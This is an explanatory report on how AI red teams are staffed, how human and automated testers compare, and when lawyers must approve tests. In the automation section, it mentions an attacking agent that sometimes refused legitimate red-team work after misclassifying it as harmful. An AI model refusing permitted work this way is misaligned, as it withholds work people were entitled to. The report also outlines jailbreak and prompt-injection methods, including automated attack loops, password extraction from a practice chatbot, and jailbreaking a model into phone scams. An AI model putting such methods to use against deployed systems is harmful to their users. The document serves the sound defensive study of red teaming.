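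### When one skill is enough

Some tests don't need both a machine learning engineer and a security expert. Suppose a public library rents a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The chatbot reads only the library's web pages, stores no personal data and can't take any action. A security expert can check the website and the account that controls the chatbot, and a librarian can check the answers. A machine learning engineer would have little to add, because the library can't retrain a rented model and a successful jailbreak would give an attacker almost nothing.

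A machine learning engineer may be enough before anyone has built a product. For example, a company choosing between two open-weight models might want to know whether either has a backdoor or has memorised private text. The engineer can test both models on an isolated computer. There is no mailbox, customer account or payment system to attack yet, but the company will need a security expert once it adds them.

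Model knowledge and attack skills both become important when a model reads material from strangers and its output can trigger an action or persuade someone to take one, as with the email assistant. Limiting the assistant to messages from colleagues would reduce the risk, but a scammer could still write to it using a colleague's stolen password.

A company that can afford only one specialist should choose based on which repairs it can make. If it rents its model, it can change the surrounding software but not the weights, so a security expert will usually be the better first choice, with a few days' help from an engineer to design the tests. A company that trains its own models can change both, and its engineers already know the models, but it may lack someone to test the whole system as an attacker would, for example by sending the assistant a dishonest email and tracing its effects through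 to the user's screen.

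## Whether the testers' backgrounds change which harms are found

People who argue for a mixed red team usually assume that a nurse, a security expert and an engineer would find different failures in the same system. They might differ in what they try, in how they judge the answers, or in how serious the failures they find are. If testers differ mainly in what they try, a company can collect ideas from many kinds of people and have a few staff carry them out. If they differ mainly in judgement, people with varied backgrounds should read the answers, and it matters less who writes the attacks. If some testers find worse failures than others, the company has a reason to pay those people to attack the system.

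### What testers try

In 2022, Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". The workers chose their own topics, and Anthropic deliberately did not define harm. Reviewers later labelled about 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks by topic, and discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common. The researchers saw no attempts to make the models write malicious code, although the training data included code. They thought testers with more specialist knowledge might have tried this.

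Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful attacks that the crowd had missed. One model, for example, produced offensive material when a tester asked it to play a malevolent character. This is consistent with background affecting what people try, but the crowd also had less reason to explore. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly. Some workers reused the same request for an insult, changing only the target and the first letter.

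About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the attacks largely reflect the choices of a small group. Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether age, gender or education made a difference because they had collected the data anonymously.

Other exercises have produced very different attacks. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared conversations from Anthropic's crowd, the 2023 DEF CON event, the study's own exercise, and a set that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to sort them into 20 groups, and labelled the groups by hand. The table gives the share of each source's conversations in five of the groups.

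| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data, including celebrities' | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

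Most of the differences between the three exercises probably come from the tasks. STAR's organisers told each tester which rule to make the model break and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. DEF CON's organisers set 21 challenges worth different numbers of points. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that testers earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

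At DEF CON, 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days, according to the organisers' count quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop. They held 17,469 conversations, about eight each, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The participants included 220 community college students, but these totals combine them with everyone else, so we can't tell from them whether students and experienced hackers tried different things.

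Ordinary users most often flagged advice and recommendations, which all three red teams almost ignored. Some of the flagged answers may have been unhelpful rather than harmful, and STAR's testers could not upload documents, which real users might do. Still, people who try to attack a model don't seem to reproduce everyday use very well.

There is better evidence that people from different countries would test for different things. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence organised tests of cultural bias in four language models, with partner institutes in nine Asian countries. Before the testing, experts from each country agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's experts included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance.

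IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) adds that positively framed questions were particularly effective at eliciting bias. For example, testers asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people. Someone who associates bias with insults might never have tried that. These results support recruiting testers from the countries where people will use a system, but they don't show whether a sociologist would test for different things than an engineer from the same country.

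A tester's training may also affect how they approach the task. Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of prompts, and wanted to know how many attacks worked and how varied they were. The other two treated it as detecting unacceptable content, much like spotting hate speech, and compared results with labels they had chosen in advance. Both studied conversations with several exchanges, but only one of the 20 did.

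The paper attributes the two approaches to academic training. But at least three of the 20 gave their field as natural language processing, as did the two who took the other approach, so training can't be the whole explanation. Interviews about people's methods also don't show which method finds more failures.

### How they judge the same answer

People often disagree about whether an attack has worked. In Anthropic's study, three reviewers rated each of roughly 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. The researchers measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

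Low agreement among reviewers does not show that their backgrounds caused it, because reviewers can also be careless or read the instructions differently. They may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers knew enough chemistry to judge a recipe for methamphetamine.

STAR tested the effect of demographic background more directly. In January 2024, 225 people attacked one of Google's models in 8,360 conversations, and 286 people, many of whom had also taken part in the attacks, judged the results. All lived in the United States. When a tester had tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, the researchers normally asked members of that group to judge the conversation. They also collected some judgements from people outside the group for comparison.

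Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the two rules together, the paper's main table gives 45% and 39%. Its text gives 30% for outsiders, which is probably a mistake, because it would make the gap more than twice as large as in the table.

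Group members and outsiders also differed in what they objected to. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which also worked well in Singapore's tests. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user wrote, and they were more inclined to excuse an answer with a disclaimer. A company that used only one kind of judge would therefore miss some of the problems the other kind noticed.

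Only 17% of these conversations had judges from both inside and outside the group, which weakens the comparison. Most of the difference in the percentages comes from people judging different conversations, some of which may have been worse than others. STAR also had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge conversations in their own fields, but did not compare their verdicts with laypeople's.

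Weidinger and colleagues also tried a way to handle disagreement that a red team could copy. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. This takes more work than a majority vote, but it lets someone who recognises a slur explain it to someone who has never heard it.

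### Whether some testers find worse failures

Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders, and so to write more realistic attacks. They assigned half of the attacks about each group to its members and half to other people. Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders, but both differences could be due to chance.

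This is fairly good evidence that testers have no large advantage in provoking a model to abuse a group they belong to. It doesn't show that the two sets of attacks were equally realistic or that the resulting answers were equally harmful. The organisers also told the testers whom to target, so the results don't show whether people would have thought to test for abuse of their own group without being asked.

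In STAR, the researchers systematically assigned testers different combinations of race and gender to target, and found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. No tester had to suspect this pattern beforehand, and a team with very different members could have found it by following the same plan.

Singapore's 2024 challenge comes fairly close to comparing experts with a wider public. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies tested the models in person. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants submitted answers they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which to accept.

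| | In-person experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Answers submitted | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |
| Accepted answers per person | About 25 | About 6 |

The online participants were as likely as the experts to be right when they thought they had found bias. Each expert produced about four times as many accepted answers as each online participant, but the experts had travelled to Singapore for a half-day of testing after preparatory workshops. The online participants could log in at any time over 12 days, and some may have spent only a few minutes testing.

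The groups may also have overlapped in expertise, since IMDA's figures don't include how many online participants were specialists. Some of the in-person experts may have known a good deal about AI as well as culture. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the organisations that sent Japan's six participants included a research centre for language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association. The acceptance rates also don't measure severity, because the annotators judged whether an answer was biased, not how much damage it could do.

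Organisers can also choose testers by their results. In the US pilot of 2024, 457 people enrolled to test three language models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second event, at a conference on machine learning and security that October. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that this team came from a wide range of backgrounds and disciplines, which suggests that the necessary skill was not limited to one profession.

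The paper doesn't say how many people from each profession enrolled or reached the top 30, so security experts could still have done much better than everyone else on average. Some of the 30 will also have been lucky. Someone who is good at extracting film spoilers may be less good at testing office software, which was the target at the second event. An organisation that wants to recruit this way should probably hold at least two qualifying rounds with different tasks.

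Medicine would be a good field for testing whether testers' backgrounds affect how serious the harms they find are, because a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose that an engineer would accept. Chang and colleagues brought clinicians and engineers together to test models in *Red Teaming Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), but a mixed exercise mainly shows what its members can find together. To separate their contributions, the organisers would need to know who wrote each prompt and give each profession similar cases and equal time.

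Testers in Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, worked under more equal conditions than in most such exercises. Over 80 specialists in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics, sociology and other fields came from 14 countries and received the same technical training. They then had three hours to extract hidden codes from seven simulated AI applications, first in English and then in a language of their region. Success meant obtaining the code, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was harmful.

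In IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), every participant solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all of them. A linguist with brief training can therefore carry out a simple attack, but the harder ones required something most participants lacked. The report divides its success rates by language and technique rather than profession, so they don't show whether the six were security experts.

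Knowing a language helped in some cases. Testers from Vietnam noticed a weakness in how the applications handled Vietnamese and finished the easy challenges within 30 minutes. The same approach worked less well in other languages, such as Malay. Attempts that relied on social or cultural framing succeeded 26% of the time in the regional languages and 38% of the time in English. This suggests that local cultural knowledge may be less of an advantage than it seems, although testers may have made different kinds of attempts in English than in the regional languages.

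Ordinary red teams are even harder to compare, because experts usually get more time and better access than crowds, and sometimes different instructions. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer about every exercise, covering how they chose the testers, what incentives and instructions they gave them, and how much time, computing power and access to the model the testers had. If organisers published the answers, readers could at least avoid comparing teams that worked under very different conditions.

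### When managers ignore a finding

A tester's background can also affect what happens after a discovery. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red teaming for generative AI. More than half had under a year's experience. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. In another, the whole red team was four part-time interns.

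One tester described an exercise on weather prediction software. The red team broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI's data. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it came from how developers had designed the system. Managers were furious and told the testers to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

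Ren and colleagues report that junior testers often had more trouble getting people to act on their findings, but their main explanation is that testing happened too late. Eleven of those interviewed said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes took place just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage was expensive and caused a delay, so managers might have resisted no matter who found the flaw. The study had no case in which a junior and a senior tester reported the same flaw, and its account of the managers' side came mostly from the people they had overruled.

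An expert's high standing can also cause problems if a company assumes that the expert's knowledge will apply to a new product. One interviewee worked on a therapy chatbot whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists knew their questionnaires well but didn't know how generative AI worked. Users who got the questionnaires from the chatbot were often confused or dissatisfied, so the company shortened the questionnaires. Someone who had watched ordinary people use the chatbot might have noticed the problem sooner than another psychologist.

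These accounts also give reason to be careful with companies' own records. If managers dismiss an intern's findings but repair whatever a famous professor reports, a count of repaired flaws will make the professor look like the better tester. A fair comparison would use the testers' original notes, including anything the company decided not to fix.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be nurses or security experts, but they can keep the other conditions equal. To test the hospital's patient-record assistant, for example, they could form some teams of four security experts, some of four nurses, some of four former patients, and some with one of each plus a machine learning engineer. Every team would have an identical copy of the assistant, the same two days, and the same pay, instructions, access and introductory training.

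The researchers would save every attempt, including the failures, and count how many different kinds of attack each team tried. This would show whether nurses test for things that security experts overlook. To compare judgement, they would ask a separate group of people from all these backgrounds to rate the same answers without knowing who had obtained them. STAR's comparison would have been more convincing if everyone had judged the same conversations in this way.

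A panel of doctors and security specialists would rate how badly each failure could hurt a patient, again without knowing which team had found it. The researchers could also plant some flaws in advance, such as a missing allergy or an account that can open every file, to see which ones each team missed. Planted flaws can't be the only measure, though, because they cover only what the researchers thought of.

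The experiment would need many teams, since one gifted tester can make a whole team look good. Anthropic's study shows why a large number of attacks is not enough, as a few dozen people wrote most of them. Suppose that 30% of the security teams and 60% of the mixed teams would find a particular serious failure. A standard formula gives the number of teams of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

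(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

With four people per team, comparing just these two kinds of team would take over 300 people, and detecting a smaller difference would take many more. That is expensive for a single hospital, but the US pilot enrolled more people.

The researchers could then repeat the test and give half the teams of each kind a full week and a version of the assistant without guardrails. If the former patients then found as many serious failures as the security experts had in two days, longer tests with better access might reasonably replace some of the experts. If the former patients still missed failures the experts had found quickly, the hospital would have a much better reason to pay for expertise.

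## How much of the team's work AI models can take over

Paying people to attack a system is expensive, so companies increasingly give part of the work to AI models, as Microsoft did with GPT-5 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. By late 2026, AI models could write and run most of the attacks in a large test and make a first judgment of the results. They also helped with the red team's other tasks, but people still made most of the decisions.

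| Task | What AI models do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Suggest risks and question a team's plans | Decide which harms matter for this product and its users |
| Writing attacks | Write and revise thousands of them | Set the goal and think of new approaches |
| Running attacks | Send, repeat and record them with little help | Decide what the test may touch |
| Judging results | Give every response a first score | Check the scores, especially in specialist fields |
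| Explaining causes | Sort failures by topic and type of attack | Trace a failure to the training, the data or the software |
| Deciding what to do | Supply examples for retraining and repeat the tests | Accept the risk, pay for a repair or delay the release |

### The automated loop

Most automated attacks on language models work as a loop. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its patient-record assistant will show one patient's records to another. A tester gives this goal to an attacking model, which writes a message to the assistant. The assistant replies, and a judge, usually another language model, scores how close the reply came to revealing the records. The attacking model then uses the reply and the score to revise its message. The loop repeats until the judge scores a reply as a success or the limit on attempts is reached.

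Revising the attack greatly raises its success rate. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an attacking agent that, in simulated customer-management software, succeeded about 37% of the time on its first try, over 85% of the time within three tries, and almost always within ten.

A team that only replays known attacks can badly overestimate how well a product resists attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Two of them stopped all but about 1% of the attacks in a fixed collection. When the researchers used a loop that adapted its attacks to the defence, over 95% got through.

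### What PyRIT does and what it leaves to people

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, began as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote for its own operations. Microsoft released it publicly in February 2024. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components, which testers can use separately or together:

- Datasets supply test prompts and templates.
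- Converters change a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by rewording it, translating it or turning it into speech.
- Targets connect PyRIT to the system under test, and to any models that help with attacking or judging.
- Scorers rate the responses, either as a simple yes or no or on a scale.
- Memory stores every exchange, including each prompt before and after conversion.
- Orchestrators combine the other parts into an attack, which may be a single message or a long conversation involving several models.

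In one demonstration, PyRIT attacked Gandalf, a practice chatbot that guards a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacking model, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels. The researchers had to describe the goal, connect PyRIT to the chatbot and build scorers to recognise a password. GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer one might get further, but someone would still have to do this preparation.

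Scripting attacks with PyRIT also takes some programming. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends the tool to red teams that want to write their own. Microsoft's *PyRIT* website now also offers a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for people who want to question a system themselves and keep track of what they find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT moved their team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. They still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. In one operation, the team tested whether a persuasive new model could carry out phone scams. They jailbroke it, told it about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so that it could talk with a victim. Standard sets of test prompts would probably have missed this risk, because they measure known harms.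 An AI model might suggest such a scenario today, but a person still has to decide whether it is worth testing.

Microsoft has also released tools for people outside the red team. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026), RAMPART lets engineers write safety tests for an AI agent while they are building it. Clarity is an AI assistant that asks product managers and engineers about their plans, including what might fail, before anyone writes code. This lets people who may never have worked on a red team choose some of the risks to consider, at a stage when changes are easier to make.

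### Comparing people with automation

Dreadnode, a security firm that sells automated red teaming, has published the largest comparison of automated and manual red teaming. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 practice challenges. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. On two challenges, nobody succeeded by hand, but at least half of those using automation did.

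"Automation" here generally meant a program that a person had set up to send many attempts, so the study mostly compares people who used software with people who didn't. Participants chose their own methods, and those who could write such a program may have been better attackers anyway. They were also more persistent, averaging 472.5 attempts in automated sessions, compared with 8 in manual ones. The researchers labelled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries usually counted as a failure of the manual approach.

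The 69.5% success rate also combines two groups. People who relied entirely on automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, and people who mixed it with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a mixture, with people thinking of approaches and software trying out the variations. This could be good advice despite the lower success rate, since people may have switched methods mainly when they were stuck on a hard challenge. People who succeeded by hand were often faster, but the paper's figures for how much faster are inconsistent.

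Nasr and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. In their online contest, more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences that the researchers' software attacked. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

The contest result was collective, and with 500 people trying, somebody is likely to succeed even if each has only a small chance. So the contest shows that people could find attacks the software had missed, but not that a typical tester would do better than the software. The two studies are compatible, because Mulla and colleagues counted how often individuals succeeded, while the contest result depended on whether anybody did. A company that can open its product to hundreds of outsiders may still learn something its software would miss, whereas a team of three would probably do better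 with automation.

Both studies used models that are now out of date. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) reports that autonomous agents have since solved most challenges of this general kind, and more efficiently than people. Dreadnode has built an agent that takes over much of the work of setting up a test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how one person told the agent in ordinary language what to test, without writing any code. The agent chose from more than 45 attack strategies, carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, scored the replies and wrote up the findings.

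The company says such work used to take weeks, and that a full assessment with the agent still takes days. It did not compare the agent's choices with those of expert testers, so the test is better evidence of speed than of skill. Llama Scout was also a mid-size model more than a year old, and probably much easier to attack than the best current models. The agent sometimes refused to do the work because the model running it misclassified a legitimate test as a harmful request. Microsoft's team avoids this problem in some attacks by using versions of powerful models without the usual safety restrictions.

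### The instructions people write

Even a fully automated attack starts from instructions, and a person usually writes them. Feffer and colleagues found 13 ways in which the instructions and conditions differed across the 228 exercises and methods in their 2026 review. They then ran simulations to see how much the instructions affect the results.

The study used instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set of instructions into nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, making 45 versions in all. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model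 then judged the 20,812 responses that were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harmful behaviour | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Attacks aimed at psychological harm worked best when the instructions named a specific harm, while those aimed at physical harm or loss of autonomy worked best when the instructions were broad. This may be because a well-guarded model refuses requests that name something very dangerous but may answer vaguer ones.

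The study also compared how much the kind of harm and the target model affected the odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A typical change, meaning one standard deviation in the statistical model, multiplied the odds by about 1.24 for the kind of harm (e^0.214) and about 1.31 for the target model (e^0.273). If attacks normally succeeded 17% of the time, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

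A company that tests two models with different instructions could therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between the models. But the 1.24 figure describes a change in what the attacker was looking for, not just in the wording, and models may have better protection against some harms than others. All the factors in the statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

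Feffer and colleagues state several other limits. They deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but not the length, examples or definitions, so the apparent effects of those three could have other causes. The main experiment used one attacking model, one judge and five open-weight targets, some of them small or compressed in ways that might have weakened their safeguards. The success rate counted mild and severe harms equally. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. But a nurse or a security expert might respond to the same instructions quite differently from an AI attacker.

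The study gives a good reason to publish a test's instructions with its results, and to have more than one kind of expert read the instructions before the test runs. If the hospital's instructions mention only stolen records, even a million automated attacks may not reveal missing allergies.

### Where AI judges go wrong

The Llama Scout test suggests why Microsoft's testers have subject experts judge specialist answers. Its software rated the severity of each finding based on how fully the model had complied with the request and the type of harm involved. A program for stealing passwords that looked complete but was useless could therefore be rated critical. The same AI model wrote the attacks and judged the results, so any error in how it classified harm could have affected both.

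A person also needs to check the headline result of that test. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, but their breakdown of the 674 attacks lists 401 complete successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, which is a success rate of 62.5%. The higher figure matches the 573 "findings" that the software recorded, 152 of them of low severity. The software seems to have counted 152 refusals as findings, since 573 is exactly 152 more than the number of complete and partial successes. Anyone comparing Llama Scout with another model would need to know this.

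An automated loop can make a judge's weaknesses worse. The attacking model searches for responses that score highly, which can include harmless ones that the judge misclassifies as harmful. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find one of these errors. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges can be manipulated in this way, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

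Having people read every conversation isn't practical for very large tests. At one minute per conversation, reading the two million that Microsoft ran against GPT-5 would take one person nearly 17 years of full-time work. A team can have people read only the responses that the judge flags, but they will then miss any harmful ones that it labels as safe, so the team also needs to check a random sample of the responses labelled safe. For the hospital's assistant, a doctor or nurse would have to do at least some of this checking.

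### From a finding to a repair

Automated tests can provide clues to the cause of a failure. In the Llama Scout test, one way of disguising a request worked every time and another only 75% of the time, so the developers would know which weakness to look at first. An engineer would still have to find out why the model was weak there. An AI agent with access to the code could probably help, but an automated loop that receives only questions and answers could not.

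Software can also do part of the repair. Dreadnode's system can export successful attacks as examples for retraining a model. In *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) describes a Microsoft tool that finds weaknesses and risks in AI agents, and reports that leaks of customer data fell from 30% to 5.9%. This is a large improvement, but someone has to decide whether 5.9% is low enough, and it almost certainly isn't for patient records.

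Someone must also decide whom to tell about the failures a red team finds. Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's harmful responses word for word, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the company had not coordinated this with Meta beforehand. The agent had found the failures in an afternoon, but people had to weigh public awareness against the risk of misuse.

### Fewer people or different work

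The case for a smaller team is fairly strong where most of the work is writing and sending attacks. One person with an AI agent can now do in hours what might have taken several people weeks. A company that employs ten testers to write variations on known jailbreaks probably doesn't need all ten.

Dheekonda and colleagues expect testers to spend less time on code and more on deciding what to test, interpreting the findings and judging how much risk is acceptable. In their own test, the attacks took three hours and produced 573 findings. If a person spent five minutes on each finding, the review would take about 48 hours. A company that cut its team because attacks had become quick to run might end up with a long list of possible failures and nobody to check or repair them. A better judge would shorten the list, but the company would need people to confirm that the judge was better.

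*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could make it harder for human testers to develop their skills. It compares red teaming to content moderation, where companies also automated difficult human work, and argues that software should support people's judgement and protect their expertise and well-being. New testers learn by making simple attacks, so if software makes all of these, a company may later have trouble finding people experienced enough to notice when the software is wrong.

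Automation can also make it easier for people who have never attacked a model to do so. In *PersonaTeaming*, a user describes an imagined person, or persona, and an AI model rewrites test prompts as that person might. A nurse, for example, could describe an exhausted colleague who wants a quick answer about a dose. The model can also invent personas, either expert attackers or ordinary users. In automated tests on six models, these attacks generally succeeded more often than those of an existing method while keeping the prompts varied, though the improvement depended on the persona.

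Eleven industry practitioners then tried an interactive version. They found the results useful and got new ideas from the AI's suggestions, even when they didn't follow them closely. Some were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful when writing as themselves than when writing as someone else. It remains unclear whether the tool would help a nurse as much as working with a security expert would. The researchers also acknowledge that invented personas only approximate real people's perspectives. A model asked to imagine a night nurse will draw on what others have written about nurses, so it may leave out what nurses know but seldom write down.

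## When legal review becomes necessary

A lawyer can join an AI red team as a tester, who tries to make the system produce something that could get its owner sued, or as an approver, who decides whether a test may go ahead. Many teams could do without a lawyer as a tester, but far fewer can do without one as an approver, because some tests are illegal even when the testers mean well. Using an AI model to run the attacks doesn't solve this, since a person still starts the test and the organisation still holds the results.

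### Lawyers as testers

Effoduh argues in *Fit for Deployment?* that lawyers should be core members of red teams, not consultants called in afterwards. Effoduh, a law professor, attacked a large language model in the summer of 2023 alongside security researchers, ethicists and engineers. When the model confidently made false statements about a living person, Effoduh considered what that person would have to prove in a defamation claim, how that varies between countries, and how anyone could show fault when software produced the words. The team also extracted fragments of what looked like training data. Effoduh wondered whether this might breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting a person's data from a model's weights is harder than deleting it from a database.

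Effoduh thinks that without a lawyer, the team might have recorded both results simply as "problematic outputs". That is plausible, but in both cases legal training helped to classify an output the team already had. The examples therefore support having a lawyer read the results more than having one write the attacks. Effoduh also argues that courtroom work trains lawyers to find the weak points in an opponent's case, and that this habit should carry over to attacking a model. However, the essay gives no example of an attack that only a lawyer thought of.

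Whether a failure breaks the law can change what a company does about it. The same reply might be lawful in the United States and prohibited hate speech in Germany, so an engineer who ranks failures by how offensive they look may fix the wrong one first. Lawyers can also suggest what to test. For example, they know which groups antidiscrimination law protects, and a team could check whether a hiring tool treats those groups worse. Some law firms now sell this as a service. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes a method that bases attacks on laws and regulations, though the firm has a commercial interest in recommending it.

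### When the lawyer can say no

An approver has more power than a tester and could misuse it. A company's lawyer works for the company, and a written finding that a product is dangerous may later help someone sue the company. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that this gives companies a reason not to create such records. A cautious lawyer might rule out the test most likely to find something serious, or keep the results from engineers who could fix the problem. Effoduh doesn't address this risk, which would remain even if every red team had a lawyer as a full member.

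An organisation can reduce the risk by limiting what the approver decides. The hospital's lawyer could say whether a test of the patient-record assistant is lawful and what changes would make it lawful, such as replacing real records with invented ones. Someone else would decide whether the possible harm is worth testing for. If the lawyer rejects a test, a written reason would show managers whether the lawyer thinks the test would break the law or is worried that the answer might embarrass the hospital. The organisation could also have one lawyer attack the system and another approve the attacks, so that nobody approves their own work.

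### Permission to attack

A company can let its staff attack its own computers, but an AI product often runs on computers that belong to several companies. A hospital, for example, might own the records and the software that displays them, rent the model from one supplier and store everything with another. Its managers can't authorise an attack on either supplier's systems. Before the red team writes its rules of engagement, a lawyer should therefore find out who owns each part of the product and what each contract allows.

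In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or exceed authorised access, and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. This makes it harder to treat a jailbreak typed into the tester's own account as a computer crime. A prompt injection that opens another customer's files is much closer to what the law prohibits. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access programs or data without authorisation.

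US testers may also run into Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts ways of getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that companies could sue researchers under both this section and computer misuse law, but that applying computer misuse law to attacks on models is complicated.

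Under US Justice Department policy since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Looking for a password leak clearly fits this definition, but trying to make a chatbot produce racist jokes may not. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. The policy also doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

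The supplier's terms of service may prohibit a test even where no law does. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the terms of leading AI companies in early 2024 and found that most jailbreaking and similar research violated them. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to create new accounts.

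Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers two kinds of protection. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their access as authorised and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. Researchers would have to avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

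The other protection, a technical safe harbour, would keep the company from suspending researchers' accounts. But a criminal can claim to be a researcher, so universities or nonprofits could check applicants in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company should not alone decide who acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

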